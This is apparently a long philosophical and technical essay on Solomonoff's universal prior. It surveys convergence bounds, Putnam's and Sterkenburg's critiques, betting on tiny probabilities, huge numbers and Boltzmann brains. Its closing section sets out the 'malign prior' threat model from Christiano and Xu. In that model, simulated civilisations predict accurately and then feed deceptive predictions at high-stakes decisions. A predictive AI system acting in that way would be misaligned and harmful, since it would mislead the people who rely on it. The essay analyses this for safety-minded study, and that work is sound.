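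Most of these results assume that the data come from a computable process, but it can be any computable process. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the guarantee to sources that a program can only approximate from below. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and show that if some computable predictor's total expected log loss stays within a fixed amount of the informed predictor's, then M's does too, even if the source is not computable.

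An agent can predict well without believing the truth. Suppose a coin's bias is an uncomputable number. M predicts the tosses well because there are computable biases arbitrarily close to the true one. But Leike points out that M can still give probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency of heads equals the true bias. An agent with M as its prior would then do well on bets about the next toss, but would accept any odds to bet against this true statement about the whole sequence.

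### Success wherever success is possible

The assumption that the world is computable is hard to check. Sterkenburg sets out a defence that instead assumes that the prediction methods people can use are computable. It follows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt to vindicate induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, since we can't rule out a world in which it fails. He hoped to show that induction succeeds if any method does.

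Reichenbach's own version used the "straight rule", which expects the frequencies observed so far to continue. Sterkenburg considers that version unconvincing, but a mixture of all computable predictors seems to do better. Each predictor starts with some positive weight, and the mixture's forecast is the weighted average of their probabilities. After each observation, the mixture multiplies every weight by the probability its predictor gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

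For example, suppose two forecasters have equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 90% and the other 30%. The mixture's probability is 60%. If it rains, the weights become 75% and 25%, so the next forecast depends more on the forecaster who did better. By the regret bound, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any forecaster in the pool by at most a fixed amount, even on uncomputable sequences. So if any computable method has low total loss, the mixture does too.

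This argument assumes very little about the world, but it supports only the long-run claim. It works with any positive starting weights, and changing them changes only the constants. It also doesn't show that the mixture converges on every sequence where some member of the pool does, which Sterkenburg says would be too much to require. A more serious problem is that a mixture of all computable predictors isn't computable, so it isn't available to anyone if only computable methods count as available.

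### Is coherence enough?

Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. A standard argument for coherence is that an agent whose probabilities break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

The universal prior doesn't quite meet this standard, because its probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1. Suppose M gives probability 0.5 to the next bit being 0 and 0.4 to its being 1. An agent that treats these as fair prices will charge 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if the bit is 0, and 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the bit is 1. If it sells both, it collects 0.9 and has to pay out 1 whichever bit comes. The agent can avoid this by rescaling the probabilities, or by treating the missing 0.1 as the chance that the sequence stops. A subjective Bayesian could accept the repaired prior as one permissible choice among many.

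Rathmanner and Hutter try to show that rationality requires this prior rather than merely permitting it. They start from a result by the physicist Richard Cox, that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, and add two maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham advised preferring simple ones. The prior follows both maxims because it gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight and gives simpler ones more. They conclude that universal induction follows from rationality, though only "in a very loose sense".

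Part of this argument can be made rigorous. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. The same reasoning applies to any other threshold, so every prior over all programs must eventually give long programs tiny probabilities. An agent that refuses to rule anything out must therefore prefer short programs, but only in a weak sense. It could still favour longer programs among the first trillion, and its probabilities could then fall by a factor of ten per bit instead of two. The argument therefore doesn't establish the odds of 1,024 to 128 to 1 on which the ticket depended.

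The convergence theorems don't determine those odds either. Sterkenburg argues that dominance makes the universal prior reliable, and that a preference for simplicity adds nothing to the proof. By the mixing lemma, a universal mixture can give almost all its weight to a favourite hypothesis and still be dominant.

Defenders can reply that coherence alone permits too much. A coherent agent may be 99.9% sure that emeralds will turn out to be grue, and it seems odd to find no fault with its reasoning. There are few other precise proposals for a stricter standard. Every Bayesian also faces the problems of needing an arbitrary starting point and recovering slowly from a bad one. These points are a good reason to take the universal prior seriously, but not to call everyone who uses another prior irrational.

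The reply also has a gap, because some universal machines favour grue too. To exclude such priors, the defender has to say which machines are natural. Young observes that any class of machines with special virtues for induction would have to exclude arbitrary choices of weights. This is a condition that an answer must meet, and the question is still open. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting all of scientific knowledge at the start of the data, so that the long record leaves the choice of machine with little effect on most predictions. This helps when the record bears on the question, but it doesn't change the odds between hypotheses that fit the whole record equally well.

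### Putnam's diagonal argument

The mixture of all computable predictors is not computable, and Putnam's argument against Carnap shows that no other design can avoid the problem. In his inductive logic, Carnap tried to define how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam treated such a definition as the design for a learning machine, and asked whether there could be a best possible one. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the argument from two requirements, and no machine can meet both. The machine should be computable, and it should eventually detect any computable pattern, meaning that the probability it gives to the pattern's next case rises above one half and stays there.

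No machine can meet both requirements, because a program can always build a sequence that the machine predicts badly. At each step, the program makes the next bit 0 if the machine assigns 1 a probability above one half, and makes it 1 otherwise.

For example, Laplace's rule sets the probability that the next bit is 1 at (ones so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2). Suppose the next bit is 0 whenever this probability is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0, and returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 1. The resulting sequence is 101010…, about the simplest pattern after constant repetition. Yet the rule gives the bits that occur probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, because it uses only counts and can't detect the alternation. A better predictor would learn to alternate, but the same method would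 produce another sequence that it also predicts badly.

Carnap replied that some patterns aren't worth learning. Putnam's example was a rule that puts red at exactly the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap said that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each case depends on a fixed number of cases just before it. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, so an adequate account of those methods must allow for it. Putnam's argument is more convincing, since someone who saw red at the first thousand primes and nowhere else would surely notice the pattern.

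Putnam thought that ordinary scientific practice escapes the argument. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they can use the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method will settle on it. Sterkenburg objects that the comparison is unfair, because the method is incomplete until we say where the proposals come from. If a computable procedure supplies them, the diagonal construction defeats the method. If we leave their source open, we can do the same for the hypotheses in a Bayesian's prior.

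Putnam's argument therefore counts against every claim to have a universal learning method, and a defender of the universal prior can fairly point out that its rivals do no better. But this defence gives up the second requirement, that the method be computable, which the universal prior must violate in order to learn every computable pattern.

### How far out of reach is the predictor?

Solomonoff and Levin's approach comes close to meeting both requirements. Suppose a program could list every computable function that gives an answer for every whole number. Another program could then take the nth function's answer to n and add 1, which would compute a function that differs from every function on the list. So no program can produce the list. This argument fails if the list may include programs that never finish, because there may be no answer to add 1 to. The theory therefore admits every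 semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, even if no program can compute it exactly. This class contains a universal mixture of its members, so a program can approximate the mixture from below too.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the usual point that programs can approximate M's probability for a whole string increasingly well. An agent that predicts or bets, however, needs a ratio of two such probabilities.

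Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate this ratio from below. Suppose one could. We could then feed the predictor ones until the program's rising estimate for another 1 passed one half, which must happen eventually because M's predictions converge when a sequence continues with ones forever. Next we could insert a 0, add ones until the estimate passed one half again, insert another 0, and so on. The result would be a computable sequence in which a 0 appears every time the estimate for a 1 passes one half. M's predictions would never converge on this sequence, but they converge on every computable sequence, so no such program exists.

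The predictor is only limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. An agent that has to bet must stop at some point. If a computable rule says when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which it fails. If no computable rule does, the agent can't follow the procedure. Treating all limit-computable predictors as available wouldn't help either, because the diagonal argument works again at that level and at every level above it.

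Defenders reply that an ideal can guide people who will never reach it. Solomonoff called algorithmic probability "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems, and Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess. A player could in principle follow every line of play to the end of the game, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching a small part of the game tree and using rules of thumb for the rest. Subjective Bayesians also depend on an ideal, since full coherence means being certain of every logical truth, however hard to prove.

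So incomputability alone doesn't show that the prior is the wrong ideal. But the comparison with chess is imperfect, because a chess program can solve positions near the end of a game exactly, and a search of known size would solve the rest. For the universal predictor, no known amount of computation guarantees an estimate within a given margin of error. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that useful approximations may be easier to find for a problem that is computable but too large to solve in practice than for one that is incomputable.

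### Neth's dilemma

Defenders usually answer worries about the choice of machine by pointing out that the priors from different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. They answer worries about incomputability by appealing to approximations. Neth argued in 2023 that they can't give both answers, and Sterkenburg builds on the same observation.

Putnam's construction produces a sequence D against a computable approximation of the universal prior, A. Another computable approximation, B, may include the program that prints D. If the world produces D, B will become nearly certain of each next bit, while A will never give it a probability above one half, so even a million shared observations will not bring them into agreement. Eventual agreement is guaranteed when each prior gives positive probability to everything that the other does. The full universal priors meet this condition,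 but their approximations may not.

A defender of the universal prior must choose between the prior itself and a computable approximation. An agent that holds the prior itself can expect its starting point to matter less over time, but it can't work out what to do because the prior is uncomputable. An approximation removes that obstacle, but the influence of the agent's starting point may then never fade. This problem remains even if everyone agrees on the machine, because there are many ways to approximate the same prior.

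A defender could require all acceptable approximations to give positive probability to the same possibilities. The approximations might then converge. But by Putnam's argument, each one rules out some computable sequence, so everyone would have to agree in advance on which patterns to ignore. The universal prior was supposed to make such agreements unnecessary.

One could also say that the agent's real probabilities are those of M, and that it uses the approximation only as a calculating tool, as someone might use a pocket calculator to find the square root of 2. This works if an agent can hold probabilities that it has no way to compute. But nothing in a physical agent's behaviour seems to show that it holds M rather than the approximation that produces all its choices. The agent also has no check on its conditional probabilities comparable to checking the calculator's digits by another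 method. The reply may preserve the prior as an ideal, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to do.

Subjective Bayesians can accept the dilemma. They never claimed that people with different priors would agree, and they expect a prior to contain assumptions about the world. The dilemma is a problem only for those who say that the universal prior avoids such assumptions.

### Is it useful advice to approximate the ideal?

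Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate the universal predictor gives almost no guidance. It doesn't specify which universal machine to use or which approximations will work better in the short run. Every computable approximation also lacks universal reliability, the one property that distinguished the ideal predictor. He thinks the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible in one's prior.

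Defenders would add that an approximation should weight hypotheses by their simplicity. Sterkenburg answers that every computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so each one favours what is simple by its own measure. The advice therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone says which measures are legitimate. He thinks it is more useful to work out what a method assumes about the world and whether those assumptions suit the problem.

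The best replies come from particular approximations. Rathmanner and Hutter describe context tree weighting, an algorithm that predicts the next symbol from the last few. It averages over all such prediction rules up to a chosen depth, giving more weight to rules with shorter codes. The number of rules grows too fast with depth for listing them to be practical, but the algorithm calculates the exact average efficiently. In this case, the idea of mixing all hypotheses and favouring short ones led to a practical algorithm.

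Some approximations also have their own theorems. A speed prior penalises programs for long running times as well as for length, which makes it computable. Leike reports a guarantee for one such prior on sources whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data. If the source is also deterministic, the number of wrong guesses in n steps grows no faster than a multiple of log n.

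Sterkenburg's verdict is therefore a little harsh on the theory as a source of ideas and proofs. But the guarantee for the speed prior depends on the assumption that the world is quick to compute, and he wants people to state and defend assumptions of that sort. An agent that prefers this prior to its rivals relies on a belief about the world. Someone without that belief could reasonably use a different prior and get different odds.

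### From total loss to a single bet

Even if we set all these objections aside and give an agent the exact values of M, the regret bound allows all the loss to fall on one prediction. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, the agent might lose one bit on each of 100 days. Or it might match the true hypothesis on every day but one, and on that day assign a probability of 2^−100, about 1 in 10^30, to what happens. An agent that bets a penny on ordinary days and its house on the exceptional one would lose very little money in the first case but would lose its house in the second.

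Rathmanner and Hutter note that the total bounds give no guarantee about any particular prediction. They also present a bound for agents that choose actions and suffer ordinary losses. Let L be the total expected loss of an agent that uses the universal predictor, and let L* be that of an agent that knows the true probabilities. Then

(√L − √L*)² ≤ 2 · K · ln 2

If the informed agent loses nothing and K is 100, the universal agent loses at most 139 units. But the theorem requires the loss on each round to lie between 0 and 1, so a unit is the largest loss possible on any round. If the agent makes thousands of penny bets and one bet of a million dollars, a unit is a million dollars and the bound is $139 million, which holds even if the agent loses the large bet. If losses have no upper limit, there is no such unit and the theorem doesn't apply.

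In a medical example from the same work, a patient has a 10% chance of having cancer, based on a test result. Missing a cancer has a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is therefore 0.009 for treatment and 0.1 for doing nothing, so the doctor should treat. The break-even probability is about 1%. If the prior based on another universal machine gave a probability of 0.5%, doing nothing would have the lower expected loss. Over many similar patients, the predictions from both machines would approach the true rate, but the first patient's treatment depends on which machine the doctor started with.

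After n ones in a row, the probability that M assigns to a 0 coming next is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, so it depends on how simple n is as well as on how long the run has been. It is higher after a million ones than after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this result by arguing that the probability is tiny in both cases, that the sum of all such probabilities is finite, and that someone unsure of the exact count would average over the possible counts, which smooths out the differences. This is a good answer for a forecaster, whose score hardly changes, but an agent with an enormous amount at stake on the next bit may choose differently after a million ones than after 982,093.

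The regret bound doesn't show that a rational agent should act on M's odds, because the bound applies equally to priors that disagree about the bet. A defense of acting on those odds has to show that a rational agent must hold this prior and no other, and the arguments from coherence, simplicity and long-run success don't establish that. It is still plausible that an expected-utility maximizer that has already adopted M would be inconsistent if it ignored M's odds just because the stakes were high.

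Waiting for more evidence is sensible if the bet can be postponed, because when the source is computable, M's odds on every future event approach the true odds with probability one. But Leike shows that, even on a computable sequence, M's remaining uncertainty about the next bit shrinks more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero. The agent therefore can't work out in advance a date by which its odds will be accurate enough for the bet.

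## How much prior mass can an unlikely hypothesis receive?

For any computable hypothesis, some universal machine gives it almost all the prior mass, by the mixing lemma, so the question has an answer only once we fix the machine. On a fixed machine, a hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits gets a mass of 2^−K in the mixture ξ. We can't compute K in general, but we can bound the mass from above with counting arguments and from below by writing a program for the hypothesis, because the shortest program can't be longer than the one we wrote. A 50-bit program, for example, guarantees a mass of at least 2^−50, or about 1 in 10^15.

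### Limits on both sides

The weights add up to at most 1, so at most 2^k hypotheses can each have a mass of 2^−k or more. Suppose a novelist makes 100 yes-or-no choices about how a world works, which allows 2^100 different stories. At most 2^80 of them, or about one in a million, can have a mass of 2^−80 or more. These are the stories with short programs, but the counting argument doesn't identify them.

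Adding details lowers the mass of a hypothesis, but a vague claim loses nothing by having many detailed versions. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, states this as a theorem. Let f be a simple program that strips the details from a description x and leaves the vaguer description y. Then, up to a constant factor,

Σ 2^−K(x), over all x with f(x) = y, equals 2^−K(y)

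The principle of indifference lacks this property because the probabilities it assigns depend on how people group the possibilities, as the example of the urn of black and white balls showed.

A related result is that if a program of L bits can approximate another prior from below, that prior assigns each hypothesis at most about 2^L times its universal mass. So no simple prior assigns any hypothesis much more mass than the universal prior does, though it is easy to write down a prior that assigns strange hypotheses much less.

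A tiny prior mass is no reason to reject a theory. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) estimates that a program for the standard model of particle physics, together with gravity, would fill about 10 pages, or 20,000 bytes. The shortest program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits, which would give our best physics a prior mass of about 1 in 10^4,800. The theory makes up for this by predicting an enormous amount of data far better than its rivals do.

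### What "unlikely" can mean

People call something unlikely because it takes a long description, because physical chance rarely produces it, or because the evidence counts against it. One of these reasons can apply without the others. For example, physics takes a long description but is supported by overwhelming evidence. "Every toss lands heads" is false of almost every coin, even though its description is short.

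A fair coin produces 1,000 heads in a row with probability 2^−1000, the same as any other particular sequence of 1,000 tosses. But if "always heads" has a 30-bit program, then by dominance the universal prior gives the run of heads a probability of at least 2^−30. A typical irregular sequence has no short program, so its prior probability stays close to 2^−1000.

Suppose the program for "fair coin" has 20 bits and the program for "always heads" has 30. Before any tosses, the prior favours the fair coin by 2^10 to 1. Each head doubles the odds of "always heads", so the odds are even after 10 heads and 2^990 to 1 in favour of "always heads" after 1,000. A single tail would refute "always heads", no matter how short its program is.

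An agent weighing a large payoff therefore has to ask why the payoff is unlikely. In a lottery known to be fair, chance sets the probability of winning, and the length of the winning number's description hardly matters. If a stranger promises a fortune, the probability of receiving it depends mostly on the length of the shortest description of a world in which the promise is true, and on how well that world fits the evidence.

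### Enormous numbers with short descriptions

A large number in a hypothesis may add very little to the length of its program. For every whole number n, up to a constant,

K(n) ≤ log n + 2 log log n

with logarithms to base 2. The first term pays for the digits, and the second pays for marking where they end. For a million, this comes to about 29 bits. Most numbers can't do much better, because the weights add up to at most 1. Hutter notes that 2^−K(n) is therefore at most 1/n for most n.

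The exceptions include numbers far too large to write out. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, one arrow stands for ordinary powers, so 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3, 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.

The number 3↑↑↑↑3, also written 3^^^^3, belongs to a series that starts with 3, where each later number is a power tower of threes whose height is the previous number. The second number is 7,625,597,484,987, the third is 3↑↑↑3, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is at position 3↑↑↑3. The observable universe is too small to hold the digits of 3↑↑↑↑3, but the rule for producing it takes only a few lines of code.

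Very small machines can also produce numbers of this sort. If a Turing machine with two symbols and five states halts when started on a blank tape, it does so within 47,176,870 steps. Ebtekar and colleagues point to a six-state machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. The machine's table has 12 entries, each with 28 possible instructions, so fewer than 60 bits can specify it. A program that simulates the machine and counts its steps needs only a fixed number of additional bits.

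So the prior mass of "N people are affected" need not fall in proportion to N. It does for a typical N, but the hypothesis has almost as much mass for some unimaginably large numbers as for some small ones.

### A tail that shrinks very slowly

The prior gives each whole number n a weight of 2^−K(n). Let T(n) be the total weight of n and all larger numbers:

T(n) = 2^−K(n) + 2^−K(n+1) + 2^−K(n+2) + …

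T(n) tends to zero because the weights have a finite sum. But it shrinks more slowly than any computable function g that tends to zero without rising, such as 1/n. The proof uses only the bound on K(n) and the fact that a fixed program's output is at most a constant more complex than its input.

Let g have fractions as its values, so that a program can compare them exactly. For each k, let f(k) be the first number at which g has fallen to 2^−k or below. A program can find f(k) by computing g(1), g(2), g(3) and so on until this happens. Describing f(k) therefore takes at most a constant more than describing k, which gives, for some constant C,

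2^−K(f(k)) ≥ 1 / (C · k · (log k)²)

Now take any large n, and let k be the largest number for which f(k) is no greater than n. Since g never rises, g(n) is at most 2^−k. The number f(k+1) is larger than n, so its weight is part of T(n). Therefore

T(n) / g(n) ≥ 2^k / (C · (k+1) · (log(k+1))²)

The numerator doubles with each step in k while the denominator grows only a little faster than k, so the ratio grows without limit, which proves the claim. The condition that g never rises is necessary because a computable function can tend to zero while jumping occasionally when programs halt, and no program can compute, for any given height, a point after which no jump exceeds it.

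Describing the number 3↑…↑3 with k arrows takes a fixed program plus a description of k. By the bound above, going from 4 arrows to 1,000 adds only about 13 bits, so the guaranteed mass falls by a factor of about 6,000, while the number becomes vastly larger.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves a companion result about growth. Let B(x) be the largest output that any program numbered up to x gives on a fixed input. Then B(x) exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. Otherwise, some computable function F would be larger than B everywhere. But a program can be built to use its own number p and print F(p), which makes B(p) at least F(p), a contradiction. The payoffs that programs describe can therefore outgrow any computable discount for their improbability, and de Blanc uses this in a theorem about unbounded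 utilities.

### The chance that a pattern breaks

Large numbers also matter when nobody has promised a payoff. M's probability for a zero after n ones is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. The lower bound holds because a program needs little more than a description of n to print n ones and then a zero. The upper bound follows from the limit on rival priors. M's probabilities for a first zero at each position add up to at most 1, and a program can approximate them from below, so they can't exceed the weights 2^−K(n) by more than a constant factor.

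Laplace's rule gives the zero a probability of 1/(n + 2). Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and so put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. His rule comes from a uniform prior over the long-run frequency of ones. Hutter considers a variant that moves half of the prior to the hypothesis that the frequency is exactly 1, which changes the probability of a zero to 1/(n + 2)². The three methods compare as follows, leaving out the unknown constant in the last column:

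| Length of the run | Laplace's rule | Variant with half on "always one" | Universal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical number near 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | between 1 in 400 million and 1 in 1 million |
| 1,048,576, which is 2^20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 1.1 trillion | at least 1 in 370 |

The universal prior gives 2^20 more weight than a typical number of its size because a program can store the number 20 and raise 2 to that power. The last column doesn't show actual probabilities because it leaves out the constant for the extra instructions. If those instructions took 20 bits, the 1 in 370 would become 1 in about 390 million, and the advantage over a typical number might disappear. The same 20 bits would matter little for 2^1000. A typical number of that size has a weight of at most 2^−1000, while a program for 2^1000 itself needs only about 17 bits plus the instructions,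 which gives it a weight of at least about 2^−37.

Hutter accepts that giving a change higher probability at simple numbers looks odd, but argues that some real processes do change at such points. Programmers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. These examples make the prior's behaviour less absurd, though they give little reason to expect the sun not to rise on day 2^20.

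Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the pattern will eventually break is always 1. After a million ones, the rule gives only a 50% chance that the next million bits will all be ones. After the same million ones, the variant gives about a 1 in a million chance that a zero will ever appear. For M, the chance of a break is the sum of the probabilities of a first zero at each later position, which is T(n) up to a constant factor. This chance therefore approaches zero as n grows, but more slowly than any computable function that steadily approaches zero.

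No evidence can push the probability of a surprise below a certain floor. Let x be any record of n bits, however regular, and y any continuation. A fixed instruction of c bits can make the machine copy another program's output for n bits and then print y. So

M(y comes next, given x) ≥ 2^−(K(n) + K(y) + c)

For example, a room holds about 10^27 air molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half, the chance of finding all of them in the left half is about 2^−(10^27). Suppose an agent has a record of 10^12 bits, and describing what it would see and feel if this happened takes 10,000 bits. Describing the length of the record takes about 50 more. M then assigns this experience a probability of at least 2^−(10,050 + c), far larger than the physical chance. Nearly all of that probability comes from hypotheses on which the known laws fail at that moment.

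### Boltzmann brains

In some models of the cosmos, matter keeps fluctuating at random for an extraordinarily long time. Occasionally, these fluctuations form a Boltzmann brain, which has false memories of an orderly past and dissolves moments later. If the universe lasts long enough, such brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so someone who is equally likely to be any observer with the same memories is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

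The conclusion undermines itself, because a Boltzmann brain's knowledge of physics is as unreliable as its other memories. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) explains that some cosmologists therefore reject any model that predicts too many of these brains.

Ebtekar and colleagues think the trouble comes from the prior and would arise even in a universe without Boltzmann brains. Someone with a uniform prior over all sequences of observations must expect any apparent order to dissolve at once, because most continuations are noise. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help if the prior is uniform over all possible states of the universe. Almost all of those states are disordered, and the distribution stays uniform as the universe evolves.

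Choosing the laws wouldn't help either, as long as entropy, the physical measure of disorder, can't decrease. To record the state of the surroundings, a memory must begin in a known state. Otherwise the recording would turn many states into one and lower the total entropy. The uniform prior provides no such blank memory. Even if we grant the person a gigabyte of it, their beliefs can never be more than a gigabyte away from complete disorder. A gigabyte is equivalent to less than 10^−13 joules per kelvin of entropy, which is too little to support belief in any large-scale order.

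The universal prior avoids this result by counting the bits needed to specify the observer's location. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* describes a program that writes out all the whole numbers in binary, one after another. The output contains every finite history of every possible universe, so the program is in one sense a very short theory of everything. But an observer must know their place in the output to predict anything with it, and specifying that place takes as many bits as the history itself. Specifying a location in an ordinary universe takes few bits. It takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among the planets, and 33 for one person among 7 billion.

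The same accounting applies to Boltzmann brains. Suppose a program simulates the universe, picks a Boltzmann brain at random and prints its memories. The probability that these match a particular record of m bits is roughly 2^−m, however many Boltzmann brains there are. The program for an ordinary observer needs about 111 bits to locate the observer, plus enough to specify whatever the laws leave to chance. The laws account for much of the rest of the record, so a long, orderly record strongly favours the ordinary observer.

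The physicist Markus Müller goes further and treats universal induction as a law of nature. On this view, which he calls algorithmic idealism, an observer is a pattern of information with no particular location in a physical world, and algorithmic probability gives the chances of what the observer will experience next. One consequence, which *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017) calls the principle of persistent regularities, is that an observer whose experience has been lawful so far should expect it to stay that way.

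Müller argues that a sudden burst of noise is hard to compress, so it has a low probability. This is true of each particular burst, but there are very many possible bursts, and the agent needs their total probability. The hypothesis "order for n steps, then noise" covers them all and has a conditional probability of at least about 2^−K(n), as in the example of the ones. For a typical large n this lower bound is tiny, so Müller's conclusion could still hold, though the probability of noise is never zero.

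The philosopher Kelvin McQueen objects that an observer's full state includes more than its conscious experience. In one of Müller's examples, an insect is about to crawl over the edge of a table. Its nervous system may carry traces of the edge even if the insect is unaware of it, which would make the fall predictable from the full state. Similarly, the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might carry traces of the chaos around it, and its full state would then make disintegration likely. McQueen thinks excluding such traces from the definition of the state would be ad hoc.

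Müller replies that the parts of a highly disordered system carry almost no information about one another, so in the vast majority of Boltzmann brains, neither the conscious part nor the rest contains traces of the surroundings. This is a good answer to the counting argument, which depends on what most such brains are like. McQueen and Müller still agree that more work is needed on what the probabilities mean and on how an observer should predict when it knows only part of its own state. The second problem is less serious for an agent that acts on M, because its data are by definition what it has access to.

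The result depends on treating memories as data. If the agent instead puts them on the oracle tape of Ebtekar and colleagues as background information and starts predicting afresh, a short program could simulate a universe, search it for brains that match the tape, pick one at random and predict what it sees next. The program wouldn't need to encode the memories, so its weight would not shrink as they grew longer. In a universe full of Boltzmann brains, it would usually predict noise. The odds against being a Boltzmann brain would then depend on a modest difference in program length.

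### Worlds that no program can compute

A hypothesis gets no mass of its own if no program can even approximate its probabilities from below. Critics see this as unjustified certainty about the world. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that nature does not seem "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

No prior can give positive mass to every possible world. At most 2^k hypotheses can each have a mass of 2^−k or more, so all the hypotheses with positive mass fit on a single infinite list. The possible biases of a coin are too numerous for such a list. A uniform prior over the biases gives each exact value a probability of zero, including 1. Laplace's rule is based on this prior, so it can never confirm that all ravens are black, however many black ravens people see. The universal prior gives positive mass to every bias that a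 program can compute, including 1, 1/2 and 1/6.

Predictive accuracy also falls little, because the regret bound doesn't depend on how the data arise. Even for a coin with an uncomputable bias, M can nearly match a predictor that starts from a uniform prior over biases. Compared with a predictor that knows the bias, the uniform-prior predictor's extra loss is about half the logarithm of the number of tosses, or 10 bits after a million tosses, plus a constant. Hutter points out that an uncomputable physical system would refute the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that computers can simulate every physical process.

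These replies don't justify giving zero prior mass to uncomputable hypotheses that a person can state in one sentence. Suppose someone claims to have a box that correctly tells whether any given program will ever halt. The counting argument doesn't prevent a prior from giving this claim some mass. We could give it mass by letting hypotheses consult such a box, but claims about a stronger box, one that answers the same question for programs that use the first box, would still get zero.

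The difference between zero and a tiny positive probability matters to an agent with something at stake, because no payoff can make up for a probability of zero. But any finite list of the box's answers is the output of some program and so receives some mass, as does every other event the agent could observe in finite time. Probabilities of zero therefore affect the agent's choices only if its utility depends on an entire infinite history or on facts it will never observe. An agent that cared whether the box was right about every program would have to act as if it were certain that the box was wrong about at least one.

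## Could agents inside simulated worlds take over the prior?

The prior gives mass to programs that compute whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent life. Paul Christiano argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that such life could use its universe's share of the prior to influence people elsewhere who rely on the prior for important decisions. Writers call a prior malign if it allows this. An agent that acts on a malign prior may get its least reliable probabilities when it makes its most important decisions.

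### How the takeover would work

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a simple use of the predictor. People feed it bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which will come from a person in a sealed room who will think for a year and then write down an answer. A good predictor therefore supplies the answer a year early. Anyone who controls the prediction controls what people do with the answer.

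Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, compares four of the many programs that could predict what a person types. The first simulates the person and the surroundings, the second simulates the Earth, and the third simulates the universe from its beginning. The third may well be the shortest of these three, since the universe probably had a simpler starting state than the Earth has now, and its long running time doesn't reduce its weight in the prior. The fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation.

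The fourth program may be short despite seeming absurdly roundabout, because an indirect method can make a program shorter. Xu compares this to starting a program with an interpreter for a more convenient language.

Christiano's argument requires a universe with short laws in which life evolves and spreads. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours. Its inhabitants might eventually work out these rules, see how simple they are, and infer that their universe has a noticeable weight in the prior. To use that weight, they would have to control an output channel, the part of their universe that the program simulating it reads to produce its bits.

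People could do this too. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could make this program print anything we liked by moving iron. The program is too complicated to have much weight, so sensible simulators would look for the simplest channels they could control and use many at once.

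The simulators would then look for people who decide by a universal prior, broadcast the data those people have seen, and keep predicting correctly until those people faced a decision the simulators cared about. The simulators would then broadcast whatever led to the choice they wanted. Xu argues that nobody has to write the lie into the program, because its inhabitants decide on it themselves. This is his answer to the objection that a program that predicts well and then starts to lie must be longer than one that only predicts well.

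### Counting the bits

One program, which we'll call the direct program, computes our universe and reads our data from it. It uses P bits to describe our universe's laws and starting state, and L more bits to find the sensor and turn its physical states into data.

The simulators' program needs U bits to specify the other universe and C bits to specify the output channel. Only some civilisations would make the attempt, which would reduce their combined weight as if their programs were W bits longer. If one in a thousand did, W would be about 10.

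The simulators also have to pick our data out of everything they could imitate. If they favoured short descriptions just as the prior does, this would cost them P + L bits, the same as the direct program. But they can skip every place where nobody decides by a universal prior, which saves them S bits. The totals are therefore

direct program: P + L

simulators' program: U + C + W + (P + L − S)

P and L appear in both totals, so the simulators' program has more weight if S is greater than U + C + W. The argument needs a simple universe, a simple channel, willing inhabitants and a large saving.

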